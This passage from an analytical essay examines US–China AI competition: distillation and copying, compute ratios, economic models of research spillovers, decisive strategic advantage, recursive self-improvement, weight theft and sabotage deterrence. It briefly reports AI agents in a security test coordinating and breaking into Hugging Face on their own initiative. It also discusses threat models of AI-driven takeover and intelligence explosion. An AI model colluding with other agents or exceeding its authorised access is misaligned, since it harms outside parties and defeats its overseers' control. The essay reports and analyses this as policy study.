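But a government could change that share by ordering companies to serve fewer customers or by putting their chips into one project. The AI Futures Project described this possibility in an older post, using figures for 2024. China then had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The group imagined a national project with 10%, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. On Gan's assumptions, a tenfold increase in compute would make research about three times as fast. In the six-month example, this would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to six. To stay in front, the leader would then have to keep more than 60% of its earlier speed, instead of 20%.

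In Gan's simulation, the follower does the same research whether the leader races or waits, which Gan lists as a limitation. A real follower would probably react. One that copied only because it was cheaper may start its own programme, while one that lacks chips would be less able to. China seems to be held back mainly by a lack of chips, which supports the case for slowing alone, but Beijing has had little reason so far to pool the chips it has.

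The follower might also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would follow an American example because it too wants AI development to be safe. The first reactions were not encouraging. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that supporters and opponents of a slowdown in Washington both wanted to contain China. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models launched that month by ten leading Chinese companies. But the large American laboratories launched or updated at least ten to 12 models in the same period, so there was no American slowdown for China to follow.

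### Whether chips matter more than methods

The case for the United States slowing down alone rests on the claims that China relies on methods and answers from American models and that chips decide who leads. These claims are in tension, because the more chips matter, the less China loses when it stops getting American methods.

The AI Futures Project takes the second view in its older post. It thinks methods leak between all the leading companies anyway, and that China's many researchers could not make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to test ideas. In its model of a later period, AI increases the research workforce a thousandfold, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast. Arbel and Tokson put more weight on methods because of o1.

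If chips decide who leads, China cannot easily pass America while America keeps using its chips. Yet most serious proposals for slowing down work by taking chips away from research. One option from August would make American companies use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for capability research. The leader in Gan's simulation starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, so that compute would fall to a tenth of its original level. If China kept using half of its compute for capability research, an America with 16 times China's total compute would have 1.6 times as much for that research. With Parrack's ratio of nine, America would have slightly less than China. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety research to advance capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute would. That would double both ratios, but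 the research would also help anyone who reads it.

By this estimate, a cut of that size leaves the United States with a thin margin, and chip export policy matters more than the exact percentage. Astral Codex Ten reports an Institute for Progress calculation that a large relaxation of export controls could reduce the American advantage in compute to about two to one. At that ratio, halving American research would eliminate the advantage. China's own chip industry will also shrink the advantage over time. CEPA, a Washington think tank, doubts that export controls can hold China back indefinitely and expects it to have advanced AI within a few years.

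### Slower releases or slower research

A Chinese laboratory can distil only models it can access, and American companies could keep improving their models internally while delaying their release. *America First* suggests that American laboratories might slow the rest of the world's progress and preserve their lead by coordinating such delays, though the post describes this as speculation.

ChinaTalk considers a six-month delay in the release of American models. If following closely saves Chinese laboratories about six months, and American companies hold each model back for six months longer, the Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. A comparison of public models might then look much as it does now, while the gap to the models inside American laboratories stayed the same or grew. The delay would not affect spies or researchers who change jobs, and it would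 not slow frontier development. People who fear what a model might do inside the company that built it would get more time for testing before release, but the company could still be training its successor.

Another option in the August post has nearly the opposite effect. Companies could release new models but could not use them for AI research until about nine months after training. Because Chinese models are about six months behind, researchers in China could then have better AI assistants than researchers in America.

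Gan finds that a rule of this kind raises the risk of global catastrophe from 80% to 87%, and that a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises it to 97%. Both rules reduce the leader's own risk when no follower exists. But they slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous point. A steady limit, with 5% of compute for capability and 25% for safety, results in a 41% risk. All four figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

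The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, because very capable AI can help with safety research and each month of slowdown then achieves more. But it concedes that spending more time at lower levels might be better where protection against theft and distillation is weak. When to slow therefore depends partly on the follower. A leader with no close rival can save its slow months for the end, but a leader whose rival is six months behind and copying may need to use some of them earlier.

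## How copying changes the leader's reasons to invest

A leader may slow down even without a treaty or safety policy, because copying leaves it too little of the return on its research. Economists call the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep "appropriability". Kenneth Arrow, then an economist at RAND, gave the classic account of what happens when that share is small.

### The return that an inventor cannot keep

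Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats invention as the production of information. Any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, so the inventor's monopoly may end with the first sale. Without legal protection, the inventor can keep the monopoly only by using the information instead of selling it. Even then, productive use reveals some of the information, and employees who change jobs take more with them.

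The law can only partly help. Arrow gives the example of someone who discovers through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. A patent might make users of the metal pay. But another inventor who hears of the result may test chemically related metals and find a better one. He has also used the first discovery, but no workable patent system could charge him for it, let alone charge everyone who benefits from what he finds. DeepSeek was in much the same position as this second inventor after OpenAI released o1.

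Arrow concludes that private firms will spend too little on research. They can't fully insure against failure, since insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed, and they keep only part of the value of a success. Because information costs no more to use a thousand times than once, any price that rewards the inventor also keeps some people from using it. He expects the shortfall to be largest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers.

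His argument also supports copying, because an economy gains most from an existing discovery when everyone can use it for free. Copying therefore spreads the benefit of old discoveries, but it weakens the incentive to make new ones. When the copier is a rival state, the leader may not want the benefit to spread either.

A laboratory that keeps its model's weights secret and sells only the model's answers has something close to the only kind of monopoly that Arrow thought could last. Distillation weakens that monopoly because a customer can reproduce part of the model's ability by training another model on the answers.

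### What a copy costs the leader

In the game described earlier, a capability keeps its full monthly value to the leader after the rival copies it. That suits a tool the leader uses itself better than a product it sells. Suppose instead that the monthly value to each side falls from 0.5 to 0.25 once both have the capability, because they now compete for customers on price. The leader's profit is then

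(v + e)L + 0.25(T - L) - C.

With the same invented numbers as before (C = 10, v = e = 0.5 and T = 36), this comes to 0.75L - 1.

| Copier's delay (L) | Leader's profit if the value holds | Leader's profit if the value halves | Highest cost worth paying if the value halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy ever appears | 26 | 26 | 36 |
| 9 months | 12.5 | 5.75 | 15.75 |
| 6 months | 11 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
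| 4 months | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| No delay | 8 | -1 | 9 |

If the copier arrives after four months instead of nine, the leader loses almost two thirds of its profit but still goes ahead. It would, however, give up a more expensive capability, one that costs 14 to develop, which is worth developing only if the copier takes nine months. The harm from copying may therefore be hard to see, because it consists of expensive projects that nobody starts.

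Price competition also changes what the follower does. If both sides develop, they compete on price from the first day and each loses 1. If the delay is under about 9.3 months, copying a rival that develops is therefore better than developing too. In the original game, the threshold was 7 months. With a nine-month delay, two sides that would have raced each other in the original game now become a leader and a copier, and the copier loses 0.75 instead of 1.

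### When both sides learn from each other

In 1984 the economist Michael Spence qualified Arrow's result. Spillovers reduce each firm's incentive to do research, but they also reduce how much research an industry needs to reach a given level of technology, because firms don't have to repeat each other's work.

A model by d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, lets one calculate both effects. Two firms make the same product. Each first chooses an amount of research, x, and then how much to produce. A firm's research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the spillover, a number between 0 and 1. If A is the unit cost before any research, firm 1 produces at a unit cost of

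A - x₁ - βx₂.

Research costs γx²/2, so each further step is more expensive than the last. The price customers pay starts at a and falls by b for each unit the firms sell. If each firm chooses its research separately, it does

x = (a - A)(2 - β) ÷ [4.5bγ - (2 - β)(1 + β)].

If they choose their research together but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a - A)(1 + β) ÷ [4.5bγ - (1 + β)²].

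The second amount is larger when the spillover, β, is above one half, because 1 + β then exceeds 2 - β. At that level, a firm's research helps its rival on balance. Two firms that decide together take that benefit into account, which a firm deciding alone does not, so they do more research. They do less when the spillover is below one half, because each firm's research then hurts the other on balance.

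The following figures use values chosen for illustration, with a - A = 10 and bγ = 2.

| Spillover (β) | Each firm's research, separate | Fall in unit cost, separate | Each firm's research, joint | Fall in unit cost, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 |

When the firms decide separately, the larger spillover cuts each firm's research by a third. Unit costs still fall by as much as they do with the smaller spillover, because each firm now gets most of the benefit of the other's work. Research spending can therefore fall without slowing progress.

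Learning from the follower can compensate the leader for being copied, but only if the follower does useful research too. Some knowledge flows back from China, such as DeepSeek's published methods for saving memory and computing. But if American discoveries still far outnumber Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk argues, the Americans learn less from China than China learns from them.

Joint research, the remedy that follows from the model, has been a real policy. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin mention the European programme ESPRIT and an American microelectronics consortium, in which competitors shared basic research but still competed for customers. Joint research is a poor fit for the United States and China because the two firms in the model want the highest combined profit, whereas a state that treats its rival's gain as its own loss has even less reason to do research that spills over. Joint research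 among American companies is easier to imagine, although its results might also leak to China.

### When copying speeds the leader up

Economists disagree about whether firms always spend less on research when they capture less of its value. *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D With Spillovers* finds that firms may, under some conditions, do more research on new products when more of their improvements in production methods spill over to rivals. An AI laboratory whose training methods leak might likewise put more work into products.

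Copying can also push a leader to develop the next generation sooner. Arrow explains part of the reason in the same article. A monopolist that earns P before an invention and P′ after it gains only P′ - P, while an inventor with no existing profits can gain all of P′. Existing profits therefore reduce a monopolist's incentive to innovate, and a copier that destroys the leader's profits removes this effect.

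In the invented game, suppose that the leader can develop a successor for 5. Its newest model earns 1 a month until the rival copies it and 0.25 a month afterwards, and any model is worthless after 36 months. If the leader launches a new model every n months, and n is at least L, its average monthly profit is

0.25 + (0.75L - 5) ÷ n.

When L is longer than about 6.7 months, the leader earns the most by replacing each model as soon as the copy appears. When L is shorter, a new model doesn't stay ahead long enough to pay for itself, so the leader keeps selling the old one until it goes out of date.

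| Copier's delay (L) | Months between launches | Research spending a month | Profit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy ever appears | 36 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 12 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 9 months | 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 7 months | 7 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 months | 36 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

As copying gets faster, the leader spends more and earns less, until it gives up. A real company would probably slow down more gradually. It would also have other reasons to hurry, since American laboratories compete with each other even when no Chinese copy exists.

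Evidence from industry is thin. Marco Ceccagnoli used a 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey of American industrial research to test a model in which some firms innovate and others do not. He found that a firm invests more in cutting costs when a larger proportion of its rivals are non-innovators, and that having such rivals reduces how much imitation by innovating firms discourages investment. This is compatible with leaders investing more to stay ahead of imitators, but it doesn't show that fear of imitation was the cause. The survey also didn't cover any firms developing language models.

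*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the opposite result for the extreme case in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once. It models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can do all their programming to AI better than the best human experts. With immediate publication, they would take 69 months, the same as an industry that decides jointly, because no laboratory could get ahead by going faster and each would bear the full danger that its research adds.

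The difference comes partly from timing. Gan's laboratories learn each other's findings immediately, equivalent to a copying delay of zero. In the invented game, a very short delay also slows the leader. Gan notes that when findings come out with a lag, the first laboratory has a head start for that long and the race partly returns. In Gan's formula, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if it has no lead. If copying limited its lead to four months, the formula would give about 40%.

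These numbers are not measurements of real companies, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. The model also leaves out customer income and foreign rivals. An American laboratory that published everything would remove its domestic competitors' reason to race, but it might also help a Chinese laboratory.

### Countries that live off the frontier

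All these models concern companies. *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) examines whether whole countries might settle permanently into leading and following. In its model, each country's inventions build on the world's most advanced technology, and a country further behind has more ideas left to adopt. To get entrepreneurs to put in the effort that innovation takes, a country has to reward success much better than failure, which leaves unsuccessful entrepreneurs poorly protected.

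In the basic version of the model, only the leading country moves the frontier, and a planner in each country weighs innovation against protecting entrepreneurs from risk. The leader has a strong reason to choose innovation because its inventions permanently raise growth everywhere, including at home. A follower that innovates more gets richer but does not grow faster in the long run, since its growth comes from the frontier, so it gives up less by protecting its entrepreneurs. The paper calls the leader's type of society "cutthroat" and the follower's "cuddly", and suggests the United States and Scandinavia as possible examples. All countries end up growing at the same rate. The followers stay poorer but may be better off overall because their people face less risk.

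The leader can't adopt the same protection as the followers without slowing growth worldwide, which would make the followers' comfortable position less attractive. If two countries start out level, each may prefer the other to lead. A country with a social democratic party strong enough to block large rewards has in effect committed itself to following, which leaves the other to lead.

In this model, free-riding gives the leader more reason to advance the frontier, because it knows that nobody else will. But the followers don't undercut the leader's prices or threaten its security, so we can infer little from the result about a leader whose follower does either.

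The model's economics are also disputed. Political scientists led by Peter Hall and David Soskice hold that more protective economies can be as rich as the American one and grow about as fast, partly by specialising in gradual improvement. Acemoglu and colleagues challenge this view, but they concede that many important innovations happen without large financial rewards, that greater equality may sometimes encourage innovation, and that Scandinavians may have chosen their institutions for reasons of history or fairness.

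China only partly resembles the followers in the model. Like them, it lags by a fairly steady margin, and its AI Plus programme mostly promotes wide use of AI. But its laboratories are short of chips, and nothing suggests that Beijing accepts second place to protect its entrepreneurs from risk. In a more general version of the model, every country can advance the frontier, and countries stay divided into leaders and followers only if the most advanced countries' inventions contribute disproportionately more to that advance. The model would therefore no longer explain a lasting division if Chinese discoveries came to matter as much as American ones.

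### A company's reasons and a state's

When copying lowers prices, the company that developed the capability loses income and its customers gain. A government cares about both. In the example with a four-month delay, customers save 0.25 a month for 32 months, or 8 in total. The company loses 2 on a project that costs 14, but the leading country gains 6 if all the customers live there.

This is the usual argument for public funding of research. Arrow thought that the best level of research would require funding from the government or another body not guided by profit and loss, and he noted that governments had long paid for research in agriculture, medicine and aeronautics. He also saw that governments would find it hard to decide how much to spend and to make sure the money was well spent.

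The second difficulty had already arisen with military aircraft. In a comment printed with Arrow's article, C. J. Hitch of RAND recalled that before the Second World War, American companies built prototypes at their own expense and the best one won a production contract. Once a new aircraft or missile cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, the Air Force chose among designs on paper and covered the winner's costs. Companies promised too much to win the contract, and the winner then had no competitor. A government that paid for frontier AI models would face similar costs and a similar temptation to commit to one company early.

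States also have a reason to hesitate that doesn't apply to companies. Arbel and Tokson argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems, and vice versa. They add that each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

Suppose the four-month project costs 10, and the country gains 10 from it, counting customers' savings, as long as the copy does no harm. If the rival uses the copy against the leader for the remaining 32 months, harm of more than about 0.31 a month outweighs the gain. A government that expected such harm would be right to hold back, provided the rival had no other way to get the capability.

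That condition often fails. If the rival would have developed the capability by itself after a year, holding back spares the leader only eight months of harm, and the rival then has the capability alone. Holding back would then make sense only if the harm exceeded 1.25 a month. Britain built the Dreadnought partly because other navies were about to build similar ships. So the argument for holding back because of leaks is strongest for capabilities that the rival could not soon develop unaided, which are also the ones that give the leader the largest advantage.

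Arbel and Tokson caution, on separate commercial grounds, against investing too much in an advantage that others can take away. Customers, they write, increasingly treat AI models as interchangeable and switch for price or convenience, and the laboratories trade places in the rankings every month. They admit that a company might still protect its position through speed, cost or reliability. If they are right, a company or its shareholders have good reason to spend less, but a government has less reason to, because its citizens benefit when models become cheap.

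One suggestion is that a lasting lead would come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power stations. A leader worried about copying can follow this advice without cutting its total spending, by moving money from things rivals can easily copy to things they can't.

### Publishing less and holding models back

A leader can also lengthen the copier's delay by publishing less. OpenAI did this when it released o1 and disclosed little about the method. But laboratories that keep their findings from China usually keep them from one another too. Arrow observes that earlier information is the main input to new research apart from the researcher's talent, so restricting it makes everyone's research less efficient. In his view, research should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Those decisions should use everything learned so far, so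 projects need to share results freely. If most research compute goes to exploration, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, several laboratories may be spending compute on the same dead ends.

Keeping the best model inside the company delays distillation without hiding research from the company's own staff. In the example, suppose that the copier needs nine months from release, and that the leader first keeps the model internal for six months. The leader still gets nine months of sales without a copy, only later. It gives up six months of sales at the end of the model's useful life, when a copy would have reduced its value to 0.25 a month. Holding the model back therefore raises profit whenever internal use is worth more than 0.25 a month. If internal use is worth 0.4 a month, profit rises from 5.75 to 6.65.

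If prices did not fall after copying, internal use would have to be worth more than 0.5 a month to justify secrecy. Price competition from copies therefore makes secrecy more attractive, especially for a laboratory that can use its best model to speed up its own research.

The calculation assumes that nobody else reaches the same capability during the six months, which is doubtful among American laboratories. A company that waits may lose its customers to a domestic competitor that releases its model sooner. A government with its own uses for a model, such as finding software flaws, has less to lose by keeping it internal.

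Holding models back has another drawback if the leader also wants both sides to slow down, because it delays the discovery of cheating. In the last part of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that have been advancing no faster than safety research. Each firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment, and only deployed capability earns money or creates danger. One firm can secretly switch to full speed, and its rival notices only when the first faster models come out. If safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed and the hidden period is six months, the cheating firm has a lead worth three months of full-speed work by the time its rival notices.

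When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however long the hidden period is. When the risk is high enough, mutual restraint can last even with a long hidden period. Between those levels, restraint can last only if the hidden period is below a certain length. The firms in this model don't choose how long to hide their work. But together with the example above, the result suggests that the months of secrecy that protect a leader from a copier also give the rival reason to suspect that the leader is racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could avoid this by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator. An evaluator could report how capable a model is without giving anyone access to its answers, so the leader might gain trust and keep most of its protection against distillation.

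### Spending, revenue and prices in 2025 and 2026

American companies have not responded to copying by spending less in total. Their investment grew very quickly while Chinese laboratories were distilling American models. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and OpenAI committed roughly three times as much to compute as the year before.

China's leading AI companies still earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the suspected copiers have not taken over the paid market. But their revenue understates what the American laboratories have lost, because much of what they release is free to download. When a customer stops paying an American laboratory and runs Kimi or DeepSeek on rented chips, the laboratory loses a sale without a Chinese company necessarily earning anything.

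Prices are consistent with both views. OpenAI charged more than thirty times as much for GPT-5.5's output as DeepSeek charges for V4-Pro's, so it evidently could keep selling its best model without matching DeepSeek's price. One would expect this while the leader has no equal, and CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind. If copies push prices down, prices should fall first for older American models that an open-weight model has already matched.

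Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports the companies' fears and adds that it "massively impacts" their business when a Chinese laboratory takes value from their work and gives it away. The article gives no sales or price figures to support this. It notes that some American developers have yet to make a profit, but a company spending heavily to grow could lose money with or without copying.

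Demand for AI grew at the same time as investment, and investment might have grown faster if the leaders could have kept more of the return. The rise in investment therefore doesn't show that copying has no effect. Copying can also force the leader to replace its models sooner, as in the launch example, which raises spending while lowering profit. High spending could be a sign of that pressure.

Much of the money also goes into things that distillation cannot copy, such as data centres. Cloud companies rent these to customers, some of whom run open-weight Chinese models. They can therefore earn more when models become cheap, even if the laboratory that developed the original model earns less. Their capital spending is a poor measure of how much anyone wants to spend on discovering new methods.

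If Arrow was right, copying should harm basic research first, and total spending would hide this because it includes buildings, chips and serving customers. It would be more useful to compare what laboratories spend on new methods that rivals can easily copy with what they spend on methods that rivals can't easily copy. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI only separates final training runs from other research compute, so it can't show whether that balance has changed.

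## When arriving second is too late

In the invented game, being late hurts a copier only for the L months it lacks the capability, after which it draws level with the leader. A government may fear a worse outcome, in which the leader uses those months to gain an advantage that the copy can't undo.

### What makes a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this fear its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to KatjaGrace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A follower can lose a great deal long before its rival dominates the world, so a weaker definition suits two competing states better. By that definition, a lead is decisive if its holder can secure a lasting advantage before the follower catches up. A six-month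 lead is decisive if the leader needs three months to secure that advantage, but not if it needs two years.

Whether arriving second is too late depends largely on what the follower already has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Bostrom compares the lag between projects with the speed of the transition to AI far beyond human ability. Leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition takes decades, a lead of that size never becomes a large gap in ability. If it takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. For transitions of intermediate length, the outcome depends largely on whether progress accelerates, because if it does, a project that starts slightly later may still be far behind in ability when the leader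 finishes.

Suppose the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, although the lag is still six months.

In Gan's model of the period in which AI comes to surpass the best human experts, progress accelerates. A leader at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and three to cover the second. At the start, a six-month lag puts a follower about 6% of the distance behind. By the model's formula, a follower that repeated the leader's path six months later would have covered only 29% of the distance when the leader finished. By then copying would be too slow to help it catch up, because copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month and the leader covers a quarter of the whole distance in its last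 month. The model's numbers are illustrative, but any path that accelerates this sharply gives a similar result.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher replying to KatjaGrace's post, thought it unlikely that one team would outcompete the rest of the world. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea that one company could take over, but a much weaker one to the idea that the United States could, since it already produces about a quarter of the world's output and could match all other countries combined by tripling its own.

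### Research that speeds itself up

The likeliest cause of such acceleration is AI that does AI research. Better models find better methods, which produce better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep speeding progress up without any more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

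return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better methods > 1.

The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of methods and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. Making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. So the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

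Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Even if that is right, and earlier models gave them no help, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. The engineers probably overestimated, which would make the true figure lower. But this figure is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points probably raised productivity more than the first ones.

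The feedback therefore does not seem to sustain itself yet, though its exact distance from the threshold is uncertain. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also think the threshold has not been reached but newer systems are approaching it. They look further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. Historical data suggest that each doubling of research effort would then make methods roughly 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient, and anything above 2 is enough for progress to accelerate. If nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a six-month lag would then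 equal five years of progress at today's pace.

Other obstacles may well prevent an explosion. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and the available data suggest that an explosion is impossible if the necessary experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more. A leader that had to train each generation from scratch could fit only two into a six-month lag, though it could keep improving the same model in the meantime. Several of the people who wrote the paper work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have better information than outsiders, but also an interest in their work appearing important.

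Automated research speeds up a leader more than a follower with weaker models and fewer chips to run them on. This is true even if the feedback isn't self-sustaining, but in that case the leader's advantage grows slowly enough that copying may still offset much of it.

### A few months alone with Mythos

A leader might also use a single capability against its rival before the rival catches up. The closest thing to a real example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper, reports that the model helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The company warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic sells the model and campaigns for tighter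 chip controls, so it has reasons to stress the danger. The number of bugs fixed also doesn't show how many an attacker could have exploited.

The first country to have a model like this can repair its own software before a rival finds the same flaws. It can also collect flaws in the rival's software, break in, and leave hidden ways to get back in. This hidden access is the advantage most likely to last after the rival catches up, because even with an equally good model, the rival still has to find an intruder who is already inside.

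Repairing software flaws conflicts with keeping them for attacks, because people in China and the United States run much of the same software. A published repair protects users in both countries, while a flaw that an intelligence service keeps for an attack stays open at home. The leader also has little time to make repairs. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A browser can update itself on most computers within days, but a power station may run old software for years because updating it would mean shutting it down. The follower's model would therefore find fewer flaws in well-maintained software but still find plenty elsewhere.

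Even a highly successful cyberattack rarely settles a contest between states. The Stuxnet worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed an estimated thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, but Iran continued enriching uranium. For cyberattacks to make an AI lead decisive, they would have to stop the follower's laboratories from ever training an equal model. Each attack would also reveal some of the leader's hidden access to the follower's systems.

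Anthropic claims that a regime with a new AI capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for finding software flaws, which requires only computers. It is less plausible for autonomous targeting, another of the company's examples, because building the weapons and training people to use them takes longer. Chan and colleagues also say that a modest military lead could become decisive in cyberspace, but they note that attack and defence there might speed up at the same pace.

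On this evidence, a few months of sole access to a model like Mythos would give its owner a good deal of intelligence and a head start on repairs, but not lasting control over a large, prepared state.

### No finish line

Arbel and Tokson think the idea of winning a military AI race is mistaken. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but military AI capabilities keep accumulating, with no such end point. Anthropic, which wants the United States to build a lead of 12 to 24 months, agrees that there is no finish line. It concludes that democracies must keep a lead, whereas Arbel and Tokson conclude that a temporary lead brings little.

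Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader could make its advantage last only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation credibly enough to force submission. Against China, each of these would mean confronting a nuclear power. They doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear systems, because many of them, like American and Russian ones, are not networked or easy to disrupt with cyber operations.

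The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not gain permanent control over the Soviet Union, which is some evidence that arriving first need not be decisive. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. Bostrom's answer, in KatjaGrace's summary, is that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage. This is relevant if the AI is in charge, but it is little help to a government trying to predict what another government would do.

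Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would keep a leader ahead. Returns to research usually diminish, and performance has grown only with the logarithm of compute. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to set the final limits, and China is building power stations very quickly. They add that a competitor would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

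Diminishing returns give a follower reason to expect that the gap will close eventually, but it still worries about what the leader might do before then. A follower that enters the same process six months later stays six months behind for as long as the process continues, and it draws level only after the leader has run into a limit. If progress accelerates, the gap in ability is widest shortly before the follower catches up.

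The nuclear argument is stronger, because a deterrent doesn't require software as good as the rival's. To neutralize that deterrent, the leading state would have to track submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down almost every missile, and it would need sensors and interceptors that factories take years to build. Six months is far too short to build them unless AI has already transformed industry. But nuclear weapons only protect a state from attack, and don't stop a rival's economy from growing to several times the size of its own.

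Arbel and Tokson concede that a system far more capable than any human could bring enormous strategic advantages. They object that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that building one before someone knows how to make it safe would be reckless. This is a good reason for the leader to hold back, but it won't reassure a follower that expects the leader to go ahead anyway.

### What a worried follower can do

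A follower that no longer thinks it is safe to wait can try to develop the capability itself. But if it has a ninth or a sixteenth of the leader's compute, as estimates suggest China does, it will probably still come second, even if it pools its chips in a single project. It therefore has reason to consider other ways to protect itself.

The follower could keep waiting and then steal the leader's model at the last useful moment. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes this strategy. In it, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights of the leading American company's model, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. If the spies act early, they get a model that will soon be out of date, but if they wait for a better one, the company may make the theft impossible first. They act in early 2027,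 when the newest model has already tripled the speed at which its developer finds better methods.

Spies who have only one chance to steal the leading company's model must decide how long to wait. If there is a 5% chance each month that the company closes their way in, waiting another month is worthwhile only if it makes the model at least 5.3% more valuable to them. When progress is accelerating, the model gains value faster than that for a long time, so the spies would tend to steal it late. The company can disrupt this plan by improving its security before automated research takes off.

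A country that stole the model wouldn't stay level with the leader for long. In the scenario, China has about an eighth of the world's AI compute, so it can run fewer copies of the stolen model as researchers than the American company can, and the company pulls ahead again with the next generation. The scenario is a story by people who expect rapid progress, and it isn't evidence that China plans such a theft.

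A state that is behind could also buy time by threatening to sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states would act to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power plants or data centres, if necessary with bombs or missiles. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to dominate. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

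Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In a RAND commentary the same year, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this scheme needs a preventive strike. A government would have to strike with incomplete evidence of how close its rival was to succeeding. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted red lines that come earlier and are easier to observe.

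Chan and colleagues' work on automated research strengthens this objection. Speeding up AI research through better methods needs no new data centres, and much of the speed-up could happen inside a company without outsiders noticing. A follower that can't see this progress might strike too late, or might strike a harmless project out of fear.

It could also blame the wrong party. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a security test, coordinated and broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for American sabotage and retaliated.

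A threat of sabotage may deter the leader even if nobody is sure it would work, because the leader could lose data centres worth billions of dollars. But the threat is more credible as a way to delay a project than as a way to stop one. The leader can rebuild its data centres, its researchers would still know the methods, and a state that bombs another nuclear power's territory risks a war worse than coming second.

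The follower can also offer the leader a bargain. In Gan's game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2, and the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, after which the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating stops paying when

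1.0q + 3.2(1 - q) ≤ 2.5,

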